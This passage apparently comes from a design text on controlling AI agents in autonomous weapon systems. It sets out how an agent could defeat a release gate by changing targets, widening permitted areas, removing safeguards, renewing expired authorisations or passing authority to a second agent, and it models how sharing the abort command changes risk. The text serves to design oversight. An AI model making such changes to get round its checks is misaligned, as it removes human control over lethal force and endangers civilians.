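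A strong gate at the release is of little use if the agent can change the conditions that the gate checks. If the agent could renew the expired authorisation in the earlier example, it could turn the gate's refusal into permission without sending any weapon command. Four kinds of change can have this effect:

- Changing the target can direct a valid authorisation at an object nobody approved. If target 7 is only a set of coordinates in a file, editing the coordinates moves the attack.
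- Widening the permitted area can bring a school or a village inside it.
- Removing a safeguard, such as the limit on the age of the target image, makes every later check weaker.
- Renewing an expired authorisation relies on an approval that somebody gave for an earlier situation, in which the truck may have been alone.

These changes are easy to misclassify because each has an exact inverse. An agent can move a boundary and then move it back, so a scheme based only on the file would classify the change as reversible. But the change is no longer reversible once a release depends on it. The mission list should therefore record what each change would permit as well as what it directly alters.

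If an agent can change the limits that a gate enforces, its mistakes in doing so can add more risk than the gate's own errors. Suppose the gate wrongly allows a release in one mission in 1,000, but the agent can redraw the permitted area and does so wrongly in one mission in 100. If each wrong boundary leads to a wrong release, about 1.1% of missions will have a wrong release, 11 times the rate from the gate's errors alone.

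All four changes therefore need the same protection as the release: an independent check, a named person's approval where the release requires it, a short expiry time and a log entry. The directive's limits on time and area also support this. Under the 2021 guide's definition, software acting as a control entity can authorise another control entity or transfer its authority. An agent with that power could give a second agent permission that nobody had given to either of them, so designers should make each grant of authority specify whether the recipient may pass it on.

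Changes that tighten the limits on an attack usually need less protection than changes that loosen them. If the agent removes a target from the list, narrows the permitted area or sets an earlier expiry time, it can prevent a correct attack but cannot cause a mistaken one. However, if an operator makes one of these changes, the agent should not be able to undo it.

### Sharing the power to abort

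More people and systems can hold the power to abort than the power to release a weapon, because any one of them can then stop a wrong attack. If four parties can each release a weapon alone, and each independently does so by mistake in 1% of missions, the chance of at least one mistaken release in a given mission is 3.9%.

Suppose 5.4% of planned releases would hit the wrong object, as in an earlier example. Each party with an abort command calls off half of the wrong attacks and 2% of the right ones, independently of the others. With a gain of 1 from a right attack and a loss of 5 from a wrong one, the results are:

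| Parties able to abort | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Right attacks called off | Expected value per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.9% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 7.8% | 0.86 |

The fourth party adds almost nothing at these values and becomes worthwhile only once the harm from a wrong attack is more than about 5.3 times the benefit of a right one. Extra parties help less if everyone watches the same blurred image, because they will then fail to notice the same wrong targets. Giving the abort command to a soldier on the ground near the truck as well would be better than giving it to a second operator at the same screen.

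The agent should be among those able to abort an attack. If it notices something odd, such as a child's bicycle beside a truck identified as military, it should be able to stop the attack without proving that it is right. It should not be able to restart the attack on its own, because resuming after an abort has the same effect as a weapon release and needs the same approval.

There are limits to how widely the power to abort should be shared. An enemy who could fake the abort command could disable the weapon, so each command must be authenticated. For US systems, the June memorandum also bars the company that supplied the model from holding an abort command. Where aborting could get people killed, as with an interceptor defending a ship, the power to call off the launch needs much stricter control.
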